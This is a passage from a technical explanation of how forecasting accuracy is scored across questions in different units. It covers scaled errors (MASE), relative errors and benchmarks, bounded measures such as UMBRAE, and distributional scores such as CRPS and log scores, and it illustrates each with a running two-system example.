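If the shocks of a random walk are independent, their variances add, so the variance after h steps is h times that of one shock. The typical distance from the starting point therefore grows in proportion to √h. If Q is calculated from one-step changes, the naive forecast scores about 1 at one step ahead and about 3.5 (√12) at twelve steps ahead.

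Averaged over steps one to twelve, it scores 2.4. The last four steps contribute 44 per cent of the sum and the first four 21 per cent, so a ranking by MASE depends more on the distant steps than the near ones. When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to the M3 data, they scaled by one-step changes at every horizon. They correctly explained that a value of 2 meant errors about twice as large as past one-step errors, but this scaling makes scores at different horizons incomparable.

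The mismatch can change which forecaster ranks first. Suppose the Bitcoin forecasts are for sixteen days ahead and those for the other three questions are for one step ahead. If the price is a random walk that typically moves 8,000 dollars in sixteen days, it moves about 2,000 in one day. Dividing by 2,000 gives a scaled error on Bitcoin of 0.5 for A and 3.0 for B. The averages become 0.73 for A and 1.04 for B, so A ranks first.

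The cure is to measure past changes over the same distance as the forecast:

Qₕ = the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₕ| over the history

*Prediction in Projection* (Garland, 2018), a thesis on forecasting irregular systems such as the workload of a running computer, defines a measure of this kind called h-MASE. Under h-MASE, the naive forecast of a random walk scores about 1 at every horizon. Hewamalage and colleagues also recommend matching the horizons, but warn that this can be complicated to implement and harder to interpret.

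Measuring past changes over the same horizon as the forecast leaves little independent data. A history of 60 months contains 48 twelve-month changes, but at most four of them do not overlap. Multiplying the one-step normaliser by √h instead is right for a random walk. If a quantity keeps returning to its usual level, though, its changes stop growing after a few steps, so this method makes the normaliser much too large and the forecasts look better than they should.

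A MASE over several steps is hard to interpret, because a score that looks very poor may be as good as any method achieves. Moghadasi and Ghaderi forecast 29 daily exchange rates for fourteen days with a seasonal lag of 7. The best model, Chronos-2, scored 2.390, and the seasonal naive forecast scored 2.405. A test found no evidence that the thirteen methods' ranks differed by more than chance.

The forecast horizon explains only part of the high score. The seasonal naive forecast uses values seven days old in the first week and fourteen days old in the second, so its expected score for a random walk of constant volatility would be (1 + √2) / 2, or about 1.2. Either the currencies moved about twice as far as usual in that fortnight, or a few series with small normalisers raised the mean. The European Central Bank quotes all these rates against the euro, so a move in the euro would have shifted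 all of them at once.

### The choice of seasonal lag

On a random walk, changes over seven days are √7, or about 2.6, times as large as changes over one day. If the exchange rates behave like one, a lag of 1 would have raised the 2.4 to roughly 6.4 with the same forecasts. The ranking of methods within the group would hardly change, but the exchange rates would count for far more in an average over all seven groups. They already make up 30 per cent of Chronos-2's total, although no method showed any skill on them.

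Practical limits sometimes determine the choice of lag. The lag for weekly data with a yearly pattern would normally be 52, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 1, as the M4 competition had, because fitting a seasonal statistical model at 52 exhausted their computer's memory. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that scaled errors are not comparable between datasets when the benchmark differs.

Using the correct lag can also distort scores. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, sorted 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition into tenths by how much information a past value gives about a later one. Two more sophisticated methods had a median MASE 29 and 37 per cent lower in the most predictable tenth than in the least, but the seasonal naive forecast's score was worse, at 1.235 compared with 0.839. Strongly seasonal series repeat closely, so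 their past seasonal changes are small, and dividing by a small Q inflates the score even when the errors are modest. The effect disappeared when Catt repeated the analysis with the ordinary naive forecast, whose error is not tied to the normaliser in this way.

### Series that hardly ever move

Franses (2016) defends MASE on statistical grounds in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test of whether one forecaster beats another, requires errors with a finite average and variance. Dividing every error by the same number keeps both finite, but dividing by the outcome, or by the naive forecast's error on the same day, may not, because the divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero.

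Franses checked this on artificial data in which the outcome depended equally on two predictors. One model used only the first predictor and the other used only the second, so neither was better. He compared 1,000 forecasts from each model and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. For squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, the test statistic followed the bell curve that the theory requires. For the two percentage errors and for errors relative to a random walk, its distribution was far from that curve.

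The argument is sound for a single series. Dividing by Q scales the average difference and its standard deviation equally, so the test gives the same result as for plain absolute errors. But a benchmark averages over many series, each with its own Q, and some Q values can be close to zero.

One of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 47 electricity series was the hydropower output of a Danish area with practically no hydropower. Every reading was zero except for one of 0.000001. That reading affects only two of the roughly 2,000 past changes, so Q is about a billionth. Two neural models forecast a small positive output and scored about 400 million and 60 million, although they missed by only about 0.4 and 0.06 in the series' own unit. The group's mean MASE for these models rose into the millions. Ranking the models on each series led to the same conclusion with or without this one.

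They now drop any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history. This removes the hydropower series but not the more common series that move rarely. Consider an interest rate that a central bank has cut twice by 0.25 points in 24 months. Its average monthly change is 0.022 points, so a forecaster who misses the next cut scores 11.5 on that question. The RMSSE is lower, at 3.4, because squaring gives more weight to the two months in which the rate moved. Setting a minimum for Q would cap such scores, but the minimum has to be in percentage points, patients or dollars, so somebody must choose one for every unit.

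### Short histories and changed conditions

Q is an estimate, even on a well-behaved series. If the past changes are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of Q is about 0.76/√n times its expected value, where n is the number of changes. That is 22 per cent for twelve changes and 8 per cent for a hundred.

The problem is worse for seasonal series, because the first seasonal change in a monthly series can be calculated only after a year. In their simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues gave the forecasters 24 months of data, which leaves twelve seasonal changes. On one seasonal process, Q varied between replications by 33 per cent of its average, compared with 9 per cent when the history was 200 months long. On a second process, the variation stayed between 34 and 44 per cent however long the history was.

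This noise does not change the ratio of two systems' errors on the same question, because both errors are divided by the same normaliser, but it does change the question's weight in the average. If Bitcoin's normaliser in the example had an error of 33 per cent, it would fall below 3,950 dollars, the point at which A overtakes B, about 6 per cent of the time. Noise also raises scores on average, because an underestimate of Q adds more to a score than an equal overestimate subtracts. With an error of 33 per cent, scores rise by roughly 11 per cent.

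Where a longer record exists, the scorer can calculate the normaliser from it even if the forecasters do not see it. Ebrahim and colleagues cut the histories of real M4 series to 24, 48 or 96 months but kept the normaliser from the full history, so the scores changed only because the forecasts did.

A long record helps only if the past resembles the present. In April 2020, US unemployment rose by about ten percentage points in a month. In a ten-year history with a typical monthly change of 0.1 points, that month would nearly double Q and cut A's scaled error on unemployment from 1.0 to about 0.55. The normaliser of RMSSE would grow more than sevenfold, and unemployment would contribute almost nothing to the average. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore prefer MASE when the data contain outliers.

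Growth has the opposite effect. Suppose Bitcoin typically moved by 800 dollars in the first half of its history, when it was much cheaper, and by 8,000 in the second half. Q is then 4,400, and the averages are 0.66 for A and 0.63 for B, almost a tie. Calculating both errors and changes from the logarithm of the price avoids this, as long as the quantity is positive and its percentage changes stay about the same size. Using only recent history also helps, but makes Q noisier.

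No choice of historical period helps when conditions change just as the forecast begins. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example in which the level of a series shifts at that point. The model's MASE was above 1, which suggests that it did worse than the seasonal naive forecast, but the seasonal naive forecast had the larger error over the test period.

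## Dividing by the error of a naive forecast

Past changes are a poor guide to a question's difficulty once conditions have shifted. Scorers can instead divide a forecast's error by the error of a simple benchmark on the same outcome. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, show why this comparison matters. One published model of share prices had an average error of only 1.3 per cent, but the price moved by about 1.2 per cent on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been more accurate.

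### Relative errors and skill scores

If y is the outcome, x the forecast and b the benchmark's forecast, then on one question

relative error = |y − x| / |y − b|

A value below 1 means that the forecast was closer to the outcome than the naive forecast was. Armstrong and Collopy call this measure the relative absolute error. They give the example of a forecast of 120 where the naive forecast is 105. If the outcome is 115, the forecast misses by 5 and the naive forecast by 10, so the relative absolute error is 0.5.

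For a group of n forecasts in the same unit, let e₁ to eₙ be the forecaster's errors and d₁ to dₙ the benchmark's errors on the same outcomes. The two usual measures are

relative MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / (|d₁| + … + |dₙ|)

Theil's U = √(e₁² + … + eₙ²) / √(d₁² + … + dₙ²)

The second measure, Theil's U, is named after the economist Henri Theil, who described it in 1966 with the naive forecast as the benchmark. Few people outside economics adopted it, and only 2 per cent of the experts in the 1982 survey preferred it. On a single question, the two measures give the same number. Over a group of questions, Theil's U suits forecasts of the mean, and the relative MAE suits forecasts of the median.

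A skill score is one minus a relative error. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast as good as the benchmark and negative for a worse one, with no lower limit. The 72.5 per cent improvement on the naive forecast in *WhatIf-Bench* is a skill score of 0.725.

The table gives the relative errors in the running example, with the naive forecast as the benchmark.

| Question | Naive forecast's error | A's relative error | B's relative error |
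|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Bitcoin price | 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| GDP growth | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.48 | 0.57 |

A now ranks first, with an average skill of 0.52 against B's 0.43, although B did clearly better on scaled errors. Bitcoin moved unusually little, so dividing by its move doubles both systems' scores on that question and gives B's large miss more weight. The ranking also depends on how the ratios are averaged, since a geometric mean would put B ahead.

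Dividing a forecaster's error by a naive forecast's error cancels the unit and the zero point, as in a scaled error. The naive forecast must also cover the same horizon as the forecaster's, so that errors on distant forecasts are not divided by one-step changes. On the exchange rates, Chronos-2's error was 0.994 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, so it had almost no skill relative to that benchmark.

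Relative errors also adjust for how hard the period turned out to be to forecast. A forecaster who predicted half of the jump in US unemployment in April 2020 would have missed by about five points. With a normaliser of 0.1 points, the scaled error would be 50, large enough to dominate most averages, while the relative error would be 0.5.

### When the naive forecast is right by luck

Suppose that Bitcoin ends at 100,100 dollars instead of 104,000. The naive forecast misses by 100 dollars, A by 2,900 and B by 2,100, so the relative errors are 29 for A and 21 for B. The averages rise to 7.7 for A and 5.4 for B, which now puts B first. The Bitcoin question accounts for about 95 per cent of each average.

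The benchmark was right by luck, because the price finished close to where it started. Nothing made this question easier beforehand. If Bitcoin's changes follow a bell curve with a typical size of 8,000 dollars, the price ends within 100 dollars of its starting point about once in 125 tries. A test with a thousand such questions would have about eight of these cases, and they would make up a large share of the total.

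Chen and colleagues found the effect in data from the M3 forecasting competition. They compared 22 methods and the naive forecast on 3,003 series, over the first six steps of each forecast. By the plain average of relative errors, the naive forecast came first with a score of 1.00, and the other methods scored between 1.41 and 3.21. The naive forecast still came first after they discarded the most extreme 3 per cent of errors. Five of the eight other measures they tried ranked it last. They attribute its first place by the plain average to outcomes on which the naive forecast was nearly exact.

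If an outcome can land arbitrarily close to the last value, any forecast other than that value has infinite expected relative error, because the ratio grows too fast as the naive forecast's error shrinks. The naive forecast always scores exactly 1, so forecasters get the best expected score by copying it, whatever they believe.

### Summing, capping and bounding

The simplest remedy is to add up the errors before dividing. Suppose the scorers ask the Bitcoin question in four successive periods. The naive forecast misses by 100, 6,000, 9,000 and 4,900 dollars, and A misses by 2,900, 4,100, 6,000 and 3,000. A's four relative errors average 7.7. But A's errors total 16,000 dollars and the naive forecast's total 20,000, so A's relative MAE is 0.80.

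Armstrong and Collopy tested this on the annual and quarterly series they took from the M-competition. When they divided errors one horizon at a time, between 2 and 4 per cent of the ratios were below 0.01 or above 10. Summing each series' errors over all horizons before dividing reduced this to less than 1 per cent. But the sum hides differences between near and distant forecasts. They compared rankings from small samples of series with the ranking of one-step forecasts on the full set. The average correlation was 0.77 when the small samples used one-step errors and 0.51 when they used summed errors.

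Summing errors before dividing also removes a bias unrelated to tiny denominators. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, compare two methods whose errors have the same variance. One method's errors follow a bell curve, while the other's are mostly small but occasionally very large. The methods have equal mean squared error. Dividing the errors forecast by forecast and taking the geometric mean gives the second method a score of 0.69, an apparent improvement of 31 per cent. Its relative MAE over a long run would be 0.80, which is the correct figure if absolute error is what matters. Davydenko and Fildes therefore recommend calculating a relative MAE for each series, and they consider the remaining bias negligible with more than about five forecasts per series.

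The four questions in the running example do not share a unit, so scorers have to limit extreme ratios one by one. Armstrong and Collopy replaced every ratio above 10 with 10 and every ratio below 0.01 with 0.01, a procedure called winsorizing. They acknowledge that their choice of limits is debatable. In the example, both systems then score 10 on Bitcoin, which removes the difference between them on that question, but Bitcoin still dominates both averages.

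Trimming discards extreme values. Davydenko and Fildes warn that this biases the average of a lopsided set of numbers. Ratios cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so cutting equal shares from both ends removes values that lie much further out at the top than at the bottom. Davydenko and Fildes trim only after taking logarithms, which makes the distribution more symmetric.

Chen and colleagues instead put the forecaster's own error into the denominator:

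bounded relative error = |e| / (|e| + |d|)

This value lies between 0 and 1, and equals one half when the forecast and the benchmark miss by the same amount. Averaging it over all forecasts gives M, and M / (1 − M) converts the average back to the scale of a ratio. This ratio is the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error, or UMBRAE, which is 1 for a forecaster who matches the benchmark. The table shows the example under each method, for both Bitcoin outcomes.

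| Measure | A, Bitcoin at 104,000 | B, Bitcoin at 104,000 | A, Bitcoin at 100,100 | B, Bitcoin at 100,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative error | 0.48 | 0.57 | 7.66 | 5.45 |
| Relative error capped at 10 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| UMBRAE | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Average scaled error | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

UMBRAE keeps B ahead in both cases, but it gains this stability by understating large errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a forecaster whose errors have the same bell-curved distribution as the benchmark's scores 1. If that forecaster's errors all double, the score rises to about 1.67, not 2. Chen and colleagues intend this, because it keeps outliers from dominating, but a UMBRAE of 1.67 therefore does not mean that errors are 67 per cent larger than the benchmark's. UMBRAE also still depends on luck. A's score more than doubles between the two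 Bitcoin outcomes, while A's scaled error hardly changes.

### Choosing the benchmark

Like any normaliser, the benchmark affects only how much each question counts, but that can change the overall ranking. Suppose hospital admissions fall every year at this time, and last year's figure for the same week was 16,000. A seasonal naive forecast would repeat that figure and miss the outcome by 1,000 instead of 5,000. A's relative error on admissions rises from 0.60 to 3.0 and B's from 0.20 to 1.0. The averages become 1.08 for A and 0.77 for B, so B overtakes A.

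The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, is the best possible forecast of a random walk, but it does badly on a series that swings up and down at every step. Hewamalage and colleagues constructed two cases in which a model had similar absolute errors. Its average relative error was 0.25 on a swinging series and 4.46 on the other, only because the naive forecast was much worse on the swinging series.

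A trend causes the same problem. On the series that climbs by 100 a month, give or take 10, a system that extends the line has a skill score of about 0.9 against the last value. The same system has no skill against a drift forecast, which also extends the line by adding the average past change to the last value.

The seasonal naive forecast suits series that repeat a pattern but is a weak baseline for others. If a daily series is a random walk, for example, a one-day-ahead forecast that just repeats the latest value has a skill score of 0.62 (1 − 1/√7) against the value from a week before the outcome.

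The *It's TIME* benchmark of time-series models (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's score on a task by the seasonal naive forecast's score. Most models improved on that forecast more on series whose statistical properties shift over time than on stable ones. The seasonal forecast adapts poorly to such shifts, as Qiao and colleagues note, so the larger gains do not show that the models forecast shifting series well. Chronos-2 ranked first on stable series, but TimesFM-2.5 overtook it on shifting ones.

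The long-run average is a sensible benchmark for quantities that fluctuate around a steady level, where it has a skill of 0.29 against the last value. But an average taken over the wrong data is very easy to beat. The 2018 measure called the root relative squared error divides by the spread of the test outcomes, so its benchmark is in effect their mean across all series. If one series stays near 100 and another near 1,000, that benchmark forecasts 550 for both. A system that simply forecast the usual level of each series could miss by 10 each time and have a skill score of about 0.98.

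Fitted statistical models are harder to beat than the last value. In the M3 results that Chen and colleagues tabulate, a simple statistical method called Theta came first on five of the nine measures. Relative MAE against the last value, averaged over the series, was 0.753 for Theta, 0.905 for the seasonally adjusted last value and 0.756 for ForecastPro, a commercial package. Because these are geometric averages, dividing one by another changes the benchmark. The same Theta forecasts therefore have a skill of 0.25 against the last value, 0.17 against the seasonally adjusted last value and 0.004 against ForecastPro. Chen and colleagues recommend a competitive benchmark, but a fitted model is harder to reproduce than the last value because its forecasts depend on the software and its settings.

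Sometimes the purpose of the test determines the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes studied a consumer-goods manufacturer whose experts revised the monthly sales forecasts that its software produced. To test whether the revisions helped, they used the unrevised forecasts as the benchmark. Over 412 products, revising cut the mean absolute error by 10 per cent on average. Downward revisions cut it by 29 per cent and upward ones by 4 per cent. Measured by MAPE, the revisions as a whole made the forecasts worse, raising the error from 48 to 57 per cent.

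A crowd of human forecasters may be the most demanding benchmark, because people know about strikes, elections and planned rate cuts that past values do not reflect. Their median forecast is expensive to collect, and a different crowd would give a different median. The comparison is fair only if the crowd answered on the same date as the AI system, since a week later they may know much more.

### What a given skill score is worth

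Even with a sensible benchmark, the same skill score can be much harder to achieve on one question than on another. Suppose a system forecasts the price of Bitcoin with 10 per cent less absolute error than a forecast that repeats the last price, which gives it a skill score of 0.1. If price changes follow a bell curve, the system must explain about 19 per cent of their variance. It would then predict the direction of the price correctly about 64 per cent of the time, and trading on its forecasts would be very profitable. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that on series close to a random walk, improvements over the naive forecast are often only a few per cent.

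Electricity demand follows much the same curve every week. Demand at the same hour a week earlier is a good forecast, and its errors come largely from holidays and differences in the weather. A system that has a temperature forecast and a calendar can remove much of that error, so a skill of 0.1 would be disappointing. If the benchmark is instead the last observed value, the comparison becomes almost meaningless, because demand at four in the morning is a poor forecast of demand at six in the evening, and any system that captures the daily cycle will score well.

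A system with a skill of 0.1 on both Bitcoin and electricity has the same average as one with 0 on Bitcoin and 0.2 on electricity, though a skill of 0.1 on Bitcoin is close to impossible. Comparing each system with the best achievable forecast would correct for this, but nobody knows how good that forecast is for a real series. Dividing by a benchmark's error therefore adjusts for how far the quantity moved, but only partly for how predictable the movement was.

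### Questions that come without a series

When a question is posed in words without past values, the scorer has to find a benchmark elsewhere. For the unemployment rate, the scorer can use the last figure published before the question date, without later revisions. For the number of deaths in the Air India crash, there is no earlier value to use as the naive forecast.

Scorers could have a fixed language model answer every question and divide each forecaster's error by the model's. This works for any question, but the model's provider may withdraw it. If the model was trained after the outcome, the answer might also be in its training data, and its tiny error would make other forecasters' ratios very large.

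Another possible divisor is the average error of all the systems in the test, which is always available and reflects how hard the question turned out to be. But each system's score then depends on which others took part. If A and B are the only entrants, dividing by their average error on each question gives 1.09 for A and 0.91 for B, so B leads. If a third system joins that repeats the last value on unemployment, admissions and growth and forecasts Bitcoin exactly, the scores become 0.79 for A and 0.97 for B. A now leads B, although neither has changed a forecast.

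*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses a small random sample as the benchmark. Its questions concern existing statistics, not future ones, but they present the same scoring problem. The statistics are 178 averages from three datasets: 43 from Glassdoor job listings, 61 from PitchBook's company finance records and 74 from a US health survey. Most cover a subgroup defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The answers can therefore be checked but are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. The model gets a description of the statistic and replies with a probability distribution.

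Renda and colleagues' benchmark estimates the average from five records drawn at random from the relevant subgroup, starting from a nearly uninformative prior. They calculate the expected error from such samples. The error ratio is the model's mean absolute error divided by the benchmark's, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's general knowledge produces estimates about as accurate as those from five patients or five job listings.

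Renda and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, all since overtaken. They left the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, out of the main comparison because it misread units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the others'. Most of the remaining models were no more accurate on average than an estimate from five records, and some were much worse. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer than the five-record estimate on 74 per cent of the health statistics, 51 per cent of the finance statistics and 37 per cent of the salary statistics. Against an estimate from thirty records, those shares fell to 38 per cent on health and 9 per cent on salaries but stayed at 51 per cent on finance, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even the average of thirty records is a poor estimate. The strength of the benchmark therefore depends on the data here too. Renda and colleagues also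 found that the models beat the five-record estimate more often than their average errors would imply, which suggests a few very large misses.

The error ratio also has weaknesses. The formula averages the model's raw errors over all the statistics in a dataset before dividing. That does little harm for salaries, but the health survey includes body weight and cholesterol, which are measured in different units, so the statistics with the largest numbers dominate the ratio. The supposedly uninformative starting belief also depends on the unit. For many quantities it is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 316. That is vague enough for a salary in thousands of dollars, but if the same salary were in dollars, it would pull the benchmark's estimate almost to zero and make almost any model look very good by comparison.

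A sample of this kind cannot serve as the benchmark for a real forecast, because nobody can draw five records from next year's hospital admissions. The closest substitute is a few past cases, such as the death tolls of earlier airliner crashes. The scorer would then have to decide which crashes count as similar, and a benchmark that included light aircraft would be far easier to beat than one limited to large jets.

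## Scoring whole distributions in different units

So far A and B have each given a single number per question. A hospital manager also needs to know how far off that number might be, because 18,000 admissions give or take 500 call for a different staff rota than 18,000 give or take 4,000. Suppose both systems now give a predictive distribution for every question, in the form of a bell curve centred on the earlier forecast with a standard deviation equal to the typical past change. For admissions, A's curve is centred on 18,000 and B's on 16,000, both with a standard deviation of 4,000. The outcome is still 15,000.

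### Pinball loss, interval score, CRPS and log score

The pinball loss grades a single quantile. If x is the forecast of the quantile at level q and y is the outcome,

pinball loss = q(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − q)(x − y) if y is below x

A's 10 per cent quantile for admissions is 12,874. The outcome is 2,126 higher, so the loss is 0.1 × 2,126, or 213. A's 90 per cent quantile is 23,126, which is 8,126 too high, so the loss is (1 − 0.9) × 8,126, or 813. Raising a forecast of the q quantile by one patient lowers the loss by q if the outcome is above the forecast and raises it by 1 − q if the outcome is below. The expected loss is lowest when the outcome has a probability of q of falling below the forecast, so forecasters do best by reporting the quantile they believe in. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error. Some researchers double the loss to make the two equal,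 as in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020).

The interval score grades a range. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval

A's 80 per cent interval runs from 12,874 to 23,126 and contains the outcome, so the score is its width, 10,252. If only 10,000 patients had come, the outcome would have fallen 2,874 below the interval, and a penalty of ten times that distance would have raised the score to about 39,000.

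Comparing forecasters only on how wide their intervals are and how often they contain the outcome can favour the wrong one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 steps of a process whose uncertainty changes over time and compared three ways of constructing 95 per cent intervals. All three contained the outcome about 95 per cent of the time. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals taken from the true distribution, but they shrank to a single point exactly when the uncertainty was greatest. On the interval score, where lower is better, the true intervals scored 9.55 and the narrowest 10.64.

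The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution. Let X and X′ be two independent random draws from the forecast, and let E stand for the average over such draws. Then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. The second subtracts half of the average distance between the draws themselves, so that the score doesn't penalize forecasters for reporting real uncertainty. For A's admissions forecast the terms are about 4,050 and 2,257, which gives a CRPS of 1,793. If a forecaster gives a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A would have scored 3,000 if it had given only its point forecast.

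CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over every quantile level from 0 to 1, so scorers who have only a few quantiles can approximate it. Epidemiologists do this with the weighted interval score.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. A's density at 15,000 admissions is 0.0000753 per patient and B's is 0.0000967, so their log scores are −9.49 and −9.24.

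### CRPS keeps the unit

Because CRPS averages distances, it has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, such as patients, dollars or percentage points. Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution exactly has an expected CRPS above zero. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. This forecaster would score 4,514 dollars on average on a question with a standard deviation of 8,000 dollars, and 0.056 percentage points on one with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

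| Question | A's CRPS | B's CRPS | A's CRPS divided by typical past change | B's CRPS divided by typical past change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 1,793 | 1,034 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Bitcoin price | 1,919 | 3,585 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| GDP growth | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 928 | 1,155 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The plain average puts A first, as it did with absolute errors, and for the same reason.

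Even when every question has the same unit, the more volatile ones can dominate the average CRPS. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, fitted a model to daily counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. When they dropped the 20 or so streets with the highest expected counts, the average CRPS fell by half. They also simulated 500 series with changing volatility and compared the true model with one whose spread was too wide and one whose spread was too narrow. The true model had the best average CRPS considerably less often than it had the best average log score. With enough data, it would score best under every proper score, but the volatile stretches had so much weight in the average CRPS that 600 observations were often too few.

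The extra weight is sometimes desirable. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defends it for epidemics because good forecasts matter most in places with many cases. Bolin and Wallin make a similar concession for disease counts by county, since weighting counties equally would give each resident of a small county more weight than each resident of a large one.

### Dividing by the normaliser of MASE

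The last two columns of the table divide each CRPS by the typical past change, which puts B first. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for time-series models, applies this kind of scaling to quantile forecasts. Its scaled quantile loss adds up the doubled pinball losses for nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 per cent, and divides the sum by the average past seasonal change, which is the normaliser of MASE. A system that gave the same number for all nine quantiles would score nine times its MASE, so apart from that constant the measure extends MASE to distributions.

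The measure also shares the weaknesses of MASE, including extremely large scores when a series has hardly ever moved, although Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in their tasks. It scores nothing below the 10 per cent quantile, so it ignores how far a forecaster thinks Bitcoin could fall in a crash.

Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that most time-series benchmarks use the weighted quantile loss instead. It pools the losses across series before dividing, much as WAPE does, so it still depends on the units.

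### Scoring on a log scale

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. For a point forecast x and outcome y, the error becomes |log(x/y)|, the measure that Tofallis proposed. The unit cancels because it appears in both x and y. A's point forecast of admissions was 20 per cent too high, giving an error of 0.18, and B's was 7 per cent too high, giving 0.06. Bosse and colleagues show that these errors stay close to sMAPE even when forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three. Forecasters don't have to submit new forecasts, because the logarithm of a quantile is the same quantile of the logged distribution.

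Their main argument is that epidemics grow by multiplication. Suppose 1,000 weekly cases double to 2,000. A forecaster who expected no growth misses by 1,000, and one who expected cases to quadruple misses by 2,000. Both misjudged the growth by a factor of two, so on the log scale both errors are 0.69.

Taking logarithms also gives large and small places about equal weight if the uncertainty is a fixed share of the level. With a spread of 20 per cent, a perfect forecast has an expected score of about 0.11 on the log scale, whether for a hundred cases or a million. For Poisson counts, taking square roots has the same effect.

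Bosse and colleagues tested this on weekly forecasts of cases and deaths that research teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022. The data covered seven models, 32 locations and forecasts up to four weeks ahead. On the ordinary scale, scores rose with the predicted number raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. A power of 1 would have meant that uncertainty was purely proportional to the predicted number, so the logarithm was a good but imperfect fit. With logarithms, the typical scores for two-week-ahead case forecasts at 10 and 100,000 predicted cases differed by about a factor of two. With square roots, they differed by more than a factor of ten.

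On the ordinary scale, models scored worst when they predicted further growth after a wave had peaked. On the log scale, they also scored badly when they missed the start of a new wave while numbers were low. Switching scales hardly changed how the models ranked on any single forecast, but it did change their ranking by average score. ILM-EKF did better on cases on the log scale, which penalised its overly high forecasts less. The Hub's baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, which made its forecasts extremely uncertain in relative terms. The ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales.

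Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. The size of this offset affects how much weight each country gets. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries counted most, and with an offset of ten times the median count, the weights were almost the same as without the logarithm. The offset is in the same unit as the data, so adding 1 barely changes a count of thousands of cases but greatly changes an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent.

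The log scale can't be used for quantities that can be negative. A's bell curve for GDP growth is centred at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so 21 per cent of the probability is below zero. Asking for the level of GDP instead of its growth avoids the problem, but the score then depends on where the scale's zero is, as percentage errors do.

The logarithm also does not adjust for differences in volatility between unlike quantities. Admissions typically move by 20 per cent and unemployment by 2.4 per cent of its level, so even perfect forecasts would have scores about eight times as large on admissions. The log scale works for the Hub because all its questions concern the same kind of process. A test that mixes epidemics with unemployment would still need a normaliser.

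### Dividing by the forecaster's own spread

Dividing a forecaster's CRPS by the CRPS it expected from its own distribution adjusts for how hard it thinks the question is, but used alone, this ratio rewards overly wide forecasts. An honest bell curve has an average ratio of 1, while an absurdly wide one gets a better ratio of 0.41, because widening the curve increases the expected CRPS faster than the actual CRPS.

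Bolin and Wallin add a charge for width. With X and X′ again as independent draws from the forecast, their scaled CRPS is

scaled CRPS = − E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ log E|X − X′|

and higher is better. To see why it rewards honesty, let x be the CRPS that the forecaster's own distribution implies and c the CRPS it will really get on average. Apart from constants, the rule penalises the forecaster by c/x + log x. For any c, this is smallest when x equals c, so claiming more or less uncertainty than one has makes the penalty worse. At that point the penalty is 1 + log c, and c itself is smallest for the honest distribution because CRPS is proper.

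Changing the unit does not change the ratio and shifts the logarithm by the same amount for every system, so gaps between systems stay the same. In the example, B leads A by an average of 0.08 in any unit. The rule also has a property that Bolin and Wallin call local scale invariance. If a forecast's centre or spread is wrong by a small, fixed fraction of the true spread, the loss compared with a perfect forecast is the same on a calm question as on a volatile one. Under CRPS that loss grows in proportion to the spread, and under squared error in proportion to its square. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to forecasts of extremes.

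Bolin and Wallin constructed an example in which the ranking of two models depends on the scoring rule. The models forecast two quantities, whose outcomes are 0 and 0.5. Both models centre their forecasts of the first quantity at 0, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 0.1. Both are badly wrong about the second quantity, with forecasts centred at 5 and 4.9 respectively. CRPS and the log score narrowly rank the model with the larger standard deviation first, because it was slightly less wrong about the second quantity. The scaled CRPS gives the sharper model the better score, −1.70 against −2.09.

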